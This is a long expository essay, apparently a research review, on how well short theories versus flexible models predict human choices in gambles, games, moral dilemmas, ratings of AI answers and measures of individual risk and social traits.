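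Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, argued that Oprea's participants were confused. Three-quarters of them got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors at exactly their expected value and the gambles as prospect theory predicts. On Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. In earlier studies, about 3% did.

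He also explained how confusion could produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. If the sure sums run from $0 to $25, people who answer at random will value a gamble at $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 and far too little for a 90% chance.

Oprea answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rates fell sharply as they worked through them. He also showed that the result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors, the average value of the mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction of prospect theory on every task. About 75% of the individual departures went that way, and the correlation between mirrors and gambles remained.

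However, a few careless participants could produce all of this. If 85% of people value the mirror at $2.50 and 15% answer at random, the median is $2.50 but the average is $4. Random answers would also depart from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts about 83% of the time, across chances of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. People who answer carelessly about mirrors probably do so about gambles too, which would create a correlation between the two.

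Simple choices avoid the problem, because random answers push choice rates toward 50% whichever option people prefer. George Wu, one of the critics, asked people to choose between sure amounts and either gambles or mirrors. They chose gambles more often when the gain was unlikely than when it was likely, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Only about half took the 10% gamble, so the result doesn't fit prospect theory perfectly, but it suggests that at least some probability weighting is a response to risk.

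Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, denied that his paper rejects prospect theory. He sees the theory as a description of behavior and asks what it describes. The answer may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict valuations, but it does matter if the constants are supposed to carry over to other tasks. The Zurich valuations came from a similar list, so careless answers would have landed near its middle too. Some of the weighting curve that made prospect theory 92% complete may therefore result from the list, though probably less of it than in Oprea's data.

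Difficulty also affects how noisy choices are. Enke and Shubatt (2023) built an index of how complex a choice between gambles is and tested it on a million decisions in 11,000 problems. The most important part of the index measures how different the gambles are beyond the difference in their expected values:

excess dissimilarity = ∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx − |EV_A − EV_B|

Here F(x) is the chance that a gamble pays x or less. In a choice between a sure 3 and a sure 2, the integral and the difference in expected value are both 1, so the excess is 0. In a choice between a sure 18 and an even chance of 64 or −33, the integral is 48.5 and the difference in expected value is 2.5, so the excess is 46. These values fit the results of the 2015 competition, where people chose far more consistently in the first problem than in the second.

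The complexity of a choice explained more of the estimated errors than the difference in value between the two options did. Its effects can also be mistaken for a preference. If 95% of people would take a very good gamble when it is simple to evaluate but only 75% do when it is complex, a model with constant noise will attribute the difference to risk aversion. A short formula for how noise varies with complexity can therefore make some of the complications in a theory of value unnecessary.

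### Gambles described in words

Outside the laboratory, people seldom see exact odds. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* studied 1,000 choices in which a language model had turned numerical gambles into descriptions without specific payoffs or probabilities. In one problem, the first option paid 1 for certain, and the second paid 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise. The second is better because it always pays more than the first. But the model described the first as appealing "for its consistency" though unable to offer surprisingly high rewards, and the second as suited to risk-takers who like the excitement of a larger possible gain. A cautious person who saw only these descriptions could sensibly choose the first.

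About 31 people answered each problem once, without feedback. Marantz and Plonsky trained models on 900 of the problems and tested them on the other 100.

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tuned on the worded problems and on numerical ones | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o, tuned on the worded problems | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o, tuned also on problems answered by BEAST | 0.0123 |
| Untuned language model answering as a participant | 0.0170 |
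| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Features based on BEAST, extracted from the text | 0.0395 |

The ranking reversed for numerical gambles, so theory helped when the inputs were numbers but not when they were words. On problems from choices13k without feedback, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0094, compared with 0.0104 for a tuned GPT-4o.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence against BEAST than it appears, because BEAST's equations were never given the payoffs they need. Instead, a language model had to judge from the text which option had, for example, the better worst case, and it could do so only roughly. Some of the differences, including the one between 0.0121 and 0.0123, are also too small to interpret with 100 test problems.

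The worded choices were still fairly predictable. The tuned GPT-4o picked the majority's choice 87% of the time. An untuned model came within 0.005 of the tuned model's squared error after a regression was fitted from its answers to people's choices, so ordinary knowledge of the language is much of what a model needs to predict these choices. Training on numerical choices also helped a little, which suggests that people weigh the options in a similar way once they have interpreted them. The rule for turning "a larger possible gain" into something like a number is very long, but people may use the same rule to understand any other sentence.

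### A few rules or an endless list?

Many psychologists think that people construct preferences on the spot instead of retrieving them from memory. If so, a model might keep growing because it needs a separate entry for every new menu, layout or wording. But if people construct their preferences by a short procedure, the model could describe that procedure instead of listing each context, so the effects of context would be compressible too.

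One leading model of the attraction effect uses the same short equation for every menu. It scores each option by its advantages and disadvantages against every other option on the menu, and gives more weight to comparisons between similar options. The target resembles the decoy and beats it, so that comparison counts heavily in the target's favor.

The data from Hasan and colleagues allow a rough test of how much detail is worth adding. Giving the target a 60% chance, instead of treating the target and competitor as equally likely, requires one constant and saves about 30 bits per 1,000 choices between them, or nearly 700 bits over the study's 22,500 such choices. Giving each of the 24 formats its own constant would save only about 115 more bits, but stating the 23 extra constants at ten bits each would take about 230. So one number describes most of the decoy's effect across these formats.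 This kind of context dependence is real, but it saves only 3% of the bits needed to record the choices, which leaves most of each choice to other causes.

The order of the options is the only format detail that might be worth including. The target's share was 66% when the order was decoy, target, competitor, and 56% when it was target, competitor, decoy. People probably compare adjacent options more, which is again a simple rule.

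The case for an endless list of exceptions is that effects have often vanished or reversed when researchers changed something apparently trivial. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reviews such findings. In a series of experiments, swapping the rows and columns of a table reversed the compromise effect and almost eliminated the attraction effect. Existing theories start from the options' attributes and don't account for how a screen displays them. However, Hasan and colleagues found the same attraction effect with options in rows and in columns (the target's share was 60% in both), so at least one of these exceptions may not belong on the list.

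Spektor and colleagues propose that many of the others come from how precisely people perceive the options. When people perceive the decoy imprecisely, they can't tell that the target is better. The two options seem similar and split the choices of people who like that kind of option, so the target is chosen less often. When people perceive the decoy more precisely, they can see that it is worse, and they choose the target more often. This would explain why the attraction effect is often weak with pictures and under time pressure. In eight experiments, the effect was reversed in the fastest decisions and appeared as usual in slower ones.

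More time doesn't always strengthen the effect. In *Fast Then Slow*, Crosetto and Gaudeul paid people to choose quickly but let them revise their choice. The effect first rose and then fell. The options had an objective value, so people who kept thinking could work out which was best. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood tested the idea that context matters only while preferences are unstable. According to Hasan and colleagues, people in that study, who chose between tasks of different length and difficulty, showed no attraction effect in any format and a weak effect in the opposite direction.

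It therefore looks plausible that a short rule can describe how context affects an option's value, but this idea has had few hard tests. According to Cai and Pleskac, nearly all experiments on context effects have used one arrangement of the options' attributes. Leading models that all produce the known effects make very different predictions for other arrangements.

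## Is there as much structure in choices that are not gambles?

A few numbers describe a gamble completely, which may be why short rules predict choices between gambles so well. Researchers have also compared how well short rules and flexible models predict how people play games against another person, respond to moral dilemmas, and rate answers written by AI systems.

### Games against another person

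In the simplest games that economists study, two players each pick one of two options, and a table shows them what each would earn from every combination. Suppose Ann chooses between A and B while her opponent chooses between C and D. A gives Ann 10 points if the opponent picks C and 40 if the opponent picks D, while B gives her 20 either way. The opponent earns 30 from C and 10 from D, whatever Ann does, so Ann should expect C and choose B. B and C together are the game's Nash equilibrium, a combination in which neither player could gain by switching alone. But if Ann ignores what the opponent earns and treats C and D as equally likely, A looks better because it gives her 25 on average.

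Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 games of this kind, or about 39 choices per game. Each person played 20 games, each against a new opponent, and saw no results until the end. The researchers' basic model gives the chance that a player picks A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)]))

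EU(A) = P(C)·u(A, C) + P(D)·u(A, D)

The function u gives the utility of a payoff and can curve to allow for risk aversion, while η controls how reliably the player picks the better option. P(C) and P(D) are the probabilities she assigns to the opponent choosing C and D. A player who reasons one step ahead assumes the opponent is equally likely to choose either. A player who reasons two steps ahead expects the opponent to reason one step ahead. If Ann reasons one step ahead and has no risk aversion, A is worth 5 points more to her than B. She then picks A 73% of the time if η is 0.2, but 56% of the time if η is 0.05.

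Zhu and colleagues measured completeness with random guessing as the baseline and a neural network as the best possible model.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps, with a separate constant for how noisy the opponent seems | 86% |
| Two steps, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 96% |
| The same, with the number of steps also varying by game | 97% |

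The model in the second row has only two fitted constants and ignores the opponent's payoffs, which are four of the eight payoffs in the game. Nash equilibrium uses all eight and predicts far worse. Some of that gap probably comes from its lack of a noise term rather than from the reasoning it assumes, as it did for prospect theory without noise in the choice prediction competitions.

The researchers got from 86% to 96% by replacing the noise constants with small neural networks that set their values separately for each game. Beliefs about the opponent's noise can change which option looks better. If Ann expects the opponent to pick C every time, A is worth 10 to her and she prefers B. If she expects C only 60% of the time, A is worth 22 and she prefers A. In the fitted model, η averaged about 9.3 for players' own choices and 1.1 for the choices they expected from opponents, so people acted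 as if their opponents were much less reliable than themselves. Letting the number of reasoning steps vary as well added only one percentage point. Games therefore seem to differ mainly in how reliably people find the better option, rather than in how many steps they reason ahead.

The networks make this model long, so Zhu and colleagues looked for a formula to replace them. They used a regression that keeps only the most useful features to predict each game's noise from its payoffs. The resulting complexity index depends on things such as how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires, how much the payoffs vary, and how unequal they are between the players. It also includes excess dissimilarity, which Enke and Shubatt had found to matter for gambles. In a second experiment, about 1,000 new people played 500 new games. In games that the index rated as complex, their choices followed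 expected utility less closely, and they took longer and felt less sure of their choices. The index's correlations with time taken and uncertainty were only 0.23 and 0.24, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in each. The 96% is for the version with networks, and the main comparison doesn't include a version that uses the index instead.

All these scores depend on how well the neural network predicts choices. On choices13k, a network of the same general kind was only about 88% complete against the estimated noise ceiling. If that were also true here, the two-constant model would be about 72% complete and the best model about 85%.

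### Whom should the car save?

The Moral Machine, a website, asked people what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. It collected about 40 million answers from more than 200 countries and territories. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyzed the 15.2 million answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups combine 20 types of character, including girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. The car has to swerve to spare one of the groups, and in some dilemmas one group is crossing illegally.

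Their starting model gives each group a value and turns the two values into a choice rate with the same formula that Peterson's team used for gambles:

value of a group = Σ (weight of each character × number of them) + Σ (weight of each rule that applies)

The simple model has 20 weights for the characters and two for rules, one about swerving and one about illegal crossing. A neural network with more than 3,000 weights predicted choices in new dilemmas better, so the simple model had missed some pattern in people's choices.

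The obvious way to find the missing structure is to look for dilemmas where the model's prediction is furthest from the data. But the expected squared gap between prediction and data has two parts:

E[(data − model)²] = E[(truth − model)²] + noise variance

With so many dilemmas, the largest gaps between the data and the model's predictions will mostly be ones where the data are wrong. In the worst case, a man, a woman, a girl and an executive were in the car's path, and a dog and three cats were on the other side. In the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans, while the simple model predicted 11.5%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of people made that choice. Chance can't produce such a difference among 649 independent answers, so the record is probably wrong.

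Agrawal and colleagues instead compared the simple model with the network, which had learned from similar dilemmas and predicted 17% in this one. The largest gaps between the two models followed a pattern. When a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side, the simple model often predicted that most people would sacrifice the person. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70% would do so, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. The simple model made this error because its combined penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally were larger than the difference in weight between a human and an animal. The researchers therefore added a rule to save humans over animals. The next cluster of gaps suggested a rule to save the young over the old. These rules matched two of the six contrasts that the website's designers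 had built into the dilemmas, so the researchers added the other four: more lives against fewer, women against men, fit people against fat people, and high status against low.

The table shows how well each model predicted answers to new dilemmas. The last column gives the approximate number of bits needed to record each answer, converted from the paper's Akaike scores.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Bits per answer |
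|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules only | 2 | 63.0% | 0.94 |
| Characters only | 20 | 71.9% | 0.84 |
| Characters and two rules | 22 | 75.6% | 0.76 |
| With the six contrasts | 28 | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| Final model | 211 | 76.8% | 0.72 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% | 0.72 |

Six extra terms closed a third of the accuracy gap to the network and nearly three-fifths of the gap in bits. Closing the rest took three more rounds and 183 more weights, for narrower groups and for combinations such as a car heading toward humans who are crossing illegally. Those weights save about 240,000 bits over the whole dataset, far more than it takes to state them. With only 50,000 answers, they would save about 800 bits but take roughly 1,800 to state, at ten bits each. The best rule for these dilemmas therefore gets longer as the data grow, as it did for the Zurich valuations.

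Psychological insight made the model shorter. When Agrawal and colleagues instead started with the characters, the two rules and all their two-way and three-way combinations, then used a statistical procedure to remove unnecessary terms, the resulting model had 181 terms and reached only 75.8% accuracy. A contrast such as young against old involves too many characters for any three-way combination to express.

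The weights can be misleading if we interpret them as values. In the final model, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333. The preference for saving the man comes mostly from a separate term for humans against animals, which has a weight of 1.034.

The researchers estimated the highest accuracy possible for a model given only the dilemma by using a lookup table that predicts the majority's answer to each one. The table was right 80.4% of the time, but they tested it on the same answers they had used to build it, so a dilemma answered only once would count as perfectly predictable. The true ceiling must therefore be below 80.4%, but it can't be below the network's 76.8%. The model with 22 weights thus achieves between 84% and 96% of the possible improvement over a coin flip.

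Some of the later terms described real effects. The final model included an exception for criminals, because people protected them less than other humans when the alternative was to kill an animal. In a new experiment on Mechanical Turk, people saved a criminal over a dog 69% of the time on average, compared with 86% for an ordinary man. On the website, the figures were 47% and 77%. The effect appeared in both samples, but the choice rates differed, much as laboratory and online choices between gambles differed.

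We can't tell from the Moral Machine results how much of the remaining error comes from differences between people and how much from people who would change their own answers. In a more direct test, reported in 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer could therefore be right at least about 82% of the time on those cases. These people were more consistent than those in most of the gambling experiments, but the comparison isn't fair because consistency depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

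### How consistent are ratings of AI answers?

AI developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these ratings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Most reward models rely on an equation that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

Here r is the score that a language model computes for an answer from the prompt and the answer. Raters should choose an answer 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher than the alternative, and 88% of the time if it scores 2 points higher. The formula is the same as for the gambles and dilemmas, but the model that computes r may have billions of weights. Developers adjust those weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which also minimizes the number of bits needed to record the choices. The model scores each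 answer independently of the other, so it can't represent the kind of context dependence found in choices13k.

Raters don't reliably make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI systems should use stored information about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. By the formula for reversal rates, 68% agreement means that the highest possible accuracy for a model of an individual rater is between 68% and 80%. With only 75 comparisons, though, the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Raters could also choose "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie.

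Different raters agree with each other about as often, or somewhat more, in other datasets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), new raters labeled comparisons that people had already checked carefully. They matched the existing labels on 81% of uncontroversial comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. In *TaP* (2025), raters agreed with each other close to 80% of the time on answers to 300 prompts. Language models matched raters even more often in some cases, up to 90% of the time. A model can match people more often than they match each other because its predictions can be less noisy than their choices. If two raters agree 80% of the time and all comparisons are equally contentious, a model that always predicts the majority's choice would match a single rater 89% of the time.

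The accuracy of reward models varies just as widely. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings on subjective questions. A model with 3 billion parameters was right 68.6% of the time, and one with 8 billion 68.7%. The small difference suggests that a larger model of the same kind wouldn't help much, though it doesn't prove that the remaining errors are noise. A reward model in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) was right about 84% of the time on a collection of about 700,000 comparisons from many sources.

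Researchers can also raise these figures by dropping the hard cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on comparisons in which one answer was much better, because the others were so inconsistent. For data from Reddit, Movva and colleagues kept only pairs of comments in which one had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Of the five datasets they compared in detail, their reward model did best on this one.

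To compare a model with the ceiling, we need several ratings of the same answers. AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons from 2023, has four ratings of each comparison. Its creators report that one rater matched the majority of the other three about 66% of the time. The best possible model would match the majority of all four raters between 66% and 83% of the time, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread across comparisons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on samples of 65 comparisons. A small reward model was right 65% of the time, or 69% after training on another 65 comparisons. GPT-4o, when asked to choose the better answer, was right 73% of the time. These models are now old, but GPT-4o and the reward model with the extra training were already within the range where the ceiling must lie.

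### Can a few principles replace a reward model?

Findeis and colleagues tried to compress the ratings into a list of rules that people can read. They showed a language model one comparison at a time and asked it for rules that might explain the rater's choice, such as selecting the more polite answer. They grouped similar rules, kept one from each group, and tested how often each rule matched the raters' choices. They then gave the best five, which they called a constitution, to a language model and checked how many ratings it could reconstruct.

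The method works when a short rule explains the choices. The researchers made up 30 comparisons that followed three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5 matched 38% of these choices when asked to pick the better answer, and 87% when given a constitution extracted from the same comparisons.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time with a constitution and 72.6% without one. With so few test comparisons, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the constitution's principles gave GPT-4o any information about people's preferences that it didn't already have.

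In a harder test, the researchers reversed every rating, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 27% without a constitution to 66% with one. This gain isn't strong evidence that five principles can carry a lot of information, because one bit, enough to say "choose the opposite", would have been sufficient. Reversing GPT-4o's ordinary choices gave 72%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can put a model into an "opposite persona" that goes against its usual preferences even where no principle applies.

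Single principles are weak predictors. Preferring the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57% of choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI systems, and applied to nearly every comparison. Preferring a numbered list applied to only 12% of comparisons in AlpacaEval, and matched 73% of the choices in those. A principle can also match people's choices without being the reason for them. For example, people may prefer long answers because they contain more information.

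Movva and colleagues took a more statistical approach. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes data with a few active features at a time, then compressed the difference. It had 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in a typical comparison. A language model described each feature in words from examples, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request". A regression then used the features to predict which answer people had chosen.

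The table compares these predictions with those of a full reward model. The scores are AUCs, which measure how well a model separates comparisons that the first answer won from those it lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | Reward model | 32 features | Share kept |
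|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement. Using 128 features instead of 32 did not improve the predictions. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies the same kind of method to six datasets and reports that only five to ten concepts account for much of what can be predicted.

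These scores come from the numerical features, and the phrases that describe those features are much less precise. When a language model used the phrases to judge which answer had more of a feature, its judgments had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the feature itself. About 20 of the 32 descriptions per dataset were statistically reliable. Someone who had only the phrases would probably predict the ratings less well than the table suggests. Still, the phrases have some connection to people's reasons. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

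The score on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, may be low partly because the features describe the answers without the prompt, and a good answer to one request can be a bad answer to another. In a separate test, letting the effect of an answer's embedding depend on the prompt raised the AUC on this dataset from 0.647 to 0.674. That is still far below the reward model's 0.789, so most of the gap has some other cause.

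The rules also differ between datasets. On LMArena, refusing a request reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the refused requests were often for unsafe material. But raters in HH-RLHF preferred refusals to answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt on HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, probably because the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. The people, prompts and answers all differ between these datasets, so the reversals don't show that any one person's preferences are inconsistent. But 32 weights fitted to one dataset can't describe what people in general like in an answer.

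### How do the domains compare?

A flexible model predicts choices better than guessing does, and in each domain we can calculate how much of that improvement a shorter rule achieves. The figure for gambles is rough and is based on Seror's refit of the models for choices13k.

| Choices | Shorter rule | Share of the flexible model's improvement | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Learned prospect theory | about 75% | Squared error |
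| Games | One step of reasoning, noise and risk aversion | 82% | Squared error |
| Moral dilemmas | 22 weights | 86% | Bits |
| Moral dilemmas | 22 weights | 96% | Accuracy |
| Ratings of AI answers | 32 features | 67% | AUC |

Choices in games and moral dilemmas seem to have about as much simple structure as choices between gambles, but the exact ranking means little. The same model of moral dilemmas scores 86% or 96% depending on the measure. The scores for gambles and games measure squared error against choice rates, which average out much of the noise, while the other scores are for single decisions. The flexible models also fall short of the best possible scores by different amounts, so the 93% on LMArena may depend as much on the reward model as on the features.

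The figure for ratings may be lower because a model of ratings has to start from raw text, rather than because tastes in AI answers are more complicated. In the games, eight numbers describe everything a player sees, and in the dilemmas, the website's designers had already reduced people to 20 types. For ratings, the sparse autoencoder uses about 49,000 numbers to turn embeddings into 32 features, in addition to the embedding model itself. Choices between gambles are also harder to predict with a short theory when the gambles are described in words instead of numbers.

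## How many numbers does it take to describe how people differ?

Suppose half of all raters choose the longer of two answers 90% of the time, and the other half choose the shorter one 90% of the time. A model of the average rater gives length a weight of zero and correctly predicts that the answers in every pair will split the votes evenly. But it predicts any one rater's choices no better than chance, and a researcher who looked only at its weights would conclude that nobody cares about length.

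Squared error can be split to show what such a model misses. If person i takes an option with probability pᵢ, the average of these probabilities is p̄, and the model predicts p̂ for everyone, then its expected error on a single choice is

(p̄ − p̂)² + variance of pᵢ between people + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part is the error in the predicted choice rate (0 in the example), the second comes from differences between people (0.16), and the third is noise in each person's choices (0.09). Tests against choice rates measure only the first part, so a model can be 100% complete on them and still miss most of what is predictable about individuals.

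One extra bit per rater, to say which half she belongs to, would reduce the bits needed to record each choice from 1 to 0.47. After two choices, the saving would exceed the extra bit. Real people seldom fall into two groups, so describing each person may take more numbers, which have to be estimated from noisy choices. The evidence from gambles is mixed. Sorting the Zurich students into three groups made about 15% of the apparent noise predictable, but no entry in the 2018 competition predicted individuals' choices better than the assumption that each person chooses as the average person does.

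### Which theory best predicts one person's choices?

*The Wisdom of Model Crowds* (He, Analytis and Bhatia, 2021) compared how well 58 published theories predicted 76,910 choices by 825 people, taken from 19 datasets. Each person answered at least 50 problems. For each person, the researchers fitted every theory to nine-tenths of the choices, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted all of them.

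A form of cumulative prospect theory had the lowest squared error, both for gambles with only gains and for those that mixed gains and losses. When He and colleagues counted wrong predictions instead, prospect theory was still best for mixed gambles, but a theory with two competing mental systems was best for gains. The best theories mispredicted about 16% of choices for gains and 29% for mixed gambles. Prospect theory was nearly complete on choice rates from most of the same experiments, so a theory can predict a group's choice rates very well and still often mispredict individual people's choices.

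No theory was best for everyone, and many were best for at least 2% of people. That is weak evidence that people decide in different ways, because if all 58 theories predicted equally well, chance alone would make each best for about 1.7%. Averaging the predictions of the five or ten theories that had best fitted a person predicted choices better than any single theory did. From this, He and colleagues concluded that the theories capture different parts of how people decide. But averaging also cancels some of the error in constants estimated from about a hundred noisy choices, so it might help even if one of the theories were true.

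### Why BEAST won the competitions but not this comparison

He et al. had left out theories that need simulations to make predictions, including BEAST. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, added BEAST and repeated the analysis after dropping four of the 19 datasets. In three of them, the problem labels didn't match the original study. In the fourth, people had answered many problems twice, so the same problem could appear in both the training and the test data.

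BEAST did fairly well on mixed gambles and poorly on gains. Plonsky, who helped develop BEAST, and Agassi then built a more flexible version, AdaBEAST, which has five constants. It drops the fixed weight on expected value and lets people use each of the biased sampling tools at a different rate. AdaBEAST came fifth among the theories on mixed gambles and tenth on gains. Its squared error was 0.005 higher than prospect theory's on mixed gambles and 0.003 higher on gains, though the difference on gains could be chance. For comparison, loosening BEAST's assumptions had cut its error on gains by 0.089.

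The competitions had also required predictions about new people. To test these, Agassi and Plonsky predicted each person's choices by averaging a theory's predictions for everyone else who had faced the same problem. Prospect theory's lead over AdaBEAST was then too small to distinguish from chance, and even the original BEAST was among the top three on mixed gambles. Prospect theory is flexible enough to fit one person's habits in one experiment, but that doesn't help to predict what someone new will choose.

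The results also depended on the choice of problems. BEAST did worst on experiments in which researchers had designed the gambles to push choices in a particular direction. AdaBEAST beat all 58 other theories in the only two datasets where all the problems were random, but those datasets cover just 90 people, and one comes from the paper that introduced BEAST. This result fits the competitions, which mostly used random problems. The competitions also included choices with feedback, which BEAST, unlike prospect theory, was designed to predict.

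Agassi and Plonsky also question whether describing how people choose requires curves that transform payoffs and probabilities. Both curves seemed essential because all the best theories in the original comparison used them, but AdaBEAST uses neither and predicts nearly as well. The constants fitted to a person therefore depend on the theory, and a good fit doesn't show that she mentally weights probabilities along a curve.

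### Do a few traits cover many preferences?

One or two constants may describe how someone values gambles, but people also differ in their attitudes to fairness, trust, delay and much else. If these attitudes are correlated, a few numbers could describe them all. Researchers look for such numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that accounts for the most variation between people, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

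In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) measured a representative sample of 1,000 American adults in 21 ways. Participants spent up to an hour on the survey and earned about $9 on average, part of which depended on their choices. The researchers kept six components, because only those accounted for more variation than the matching components in random data.

| Component | Main measures | Share of variation |
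|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Altruism, trust, returning favors | 14% |
| Risk aversion when selling | Selling price of a lottery ticket, sure sums considered as good as a gamble | 13% |
| Inequality aversion and risk aversion when buying | Dislike of having more or less than others, buying price of a lottery ticket | 11% |
| Overconfidence | Three kinds of overconfidence | 8% |
| Impulsivity | Paying to punish others, impatience | 8% |
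| Uncertainty | Dislike of unknown odds and of gambles with several stages | 7% |

Together, the six components account for 60% of the variation. If the 21 measures were unrelated, any six of them would contain 29% of it, so the measures overlap a good deal, but 40% is still specific to single measures. Another common rule for choosing the number of components would give eight, with generosity and overconfidence each split in two. The number also depends on what the researchers chose to measure. They had only one measure of patience, so patience was unlikely to form its own component, and the six components leave 65% of its variation unexplained.

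The most surprising result is that risk has two components. Someone who likes gambling should both ask more for a lottery ticket and pay more for one, yet the correlation between people's selling and buying prices was close to zero (−0.11). So one number for risk aversion is not enough even for simple lotteries. The two components match two forms of question: measures that held the gamble fixed and varied the money correlated with each other, and so did those that held a sum of money fixed and varied the gamble. Chapman and colleagues think people treat the fixed item as a reference point, but found that existing theories of reference points don't fit the rest of the pattern.

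### How noise hides the links between traits

Noise in the measures makes traits look less related than they are. If the errors in two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A measure's reliability is the correlation between two separate attempts to measure the same thing. In Chapman's survey, reliability was only 0.37 for overestimating one's own score and 0.30 for overestimating one's rank. Even if these were the same trait, their measures would correlate at 0.33. A researcher who didn't correct for noise might then mistake that one trait for two nearly separate ones and use two numbers to describe it instead of one.

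Chapman and colleagues therefore asked most of their questions twice in slightly different forms and used each answer to correct for the error in the other. Noise could also create false correlations. The scores for dislike of unknown odds and dislike of multistage gambles both depended on the value a person gave to an ordinary gamble, so someone who happened to overvalue that gamble would seem to dislike both alternatives. The researchers avoided this by using a different valuation of the ordinary gamble for each score.

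Because they corrected the correlations before looking for components, the 60% refers to variation in the underlying traits. The six numbers would account for less of the variation in people's actual answers.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) found much weaker links in a study of risk-taking, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin over a full day. The measures included questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon that might burst. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated everything.

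| Type of measure | Number | Average correlation with others of the same type | Average correlation with itself six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported willingness to take risks | 22 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Frequency of risky activities | 8 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Behavioral tasks | 9 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The researchers then fitted a model with one general factor, which could affect every measure, and seven specific ones for areas such as health, money and traffic. The general factor was very stable, with scores taken six months apart correlating at 0.85. But the eight factors together accounted for only 31% of the variation, compared with about 50% for similar models of intelligence tests. The general factor accounted for about 19% of the total variation, or 61% of what the eight factors explained, and almost none of that came from the tasks.

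What people reported had an average correlation of only 0.06 with how they behaved in the tasks, and noise can't explain the gap. With reliabilities of 0.68 for the reports and 0.46 for the tasks, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.11. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, and the gap remained.

The self-reports might agree with each other only because people like to present themselves consistently. Frey and colleagues reply that the general factor also covered reports of specific activities, such as smoking. They also cite research on impulsivity in which descriptions by people who knew the participants correlated at about 0.5 with the participants' self-descriptions, but at only about 0.1 with behavioral tasks. The tasks may instead measure how someone responds to a particular game. The balloon task and a lottery have little in common,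 whereas many of Chapman's measures used the same list of choices, which probably helps explain why they formed clearer groups. Frey's lottery tasks shared a factor of their own, but it was much less stable than the general one.

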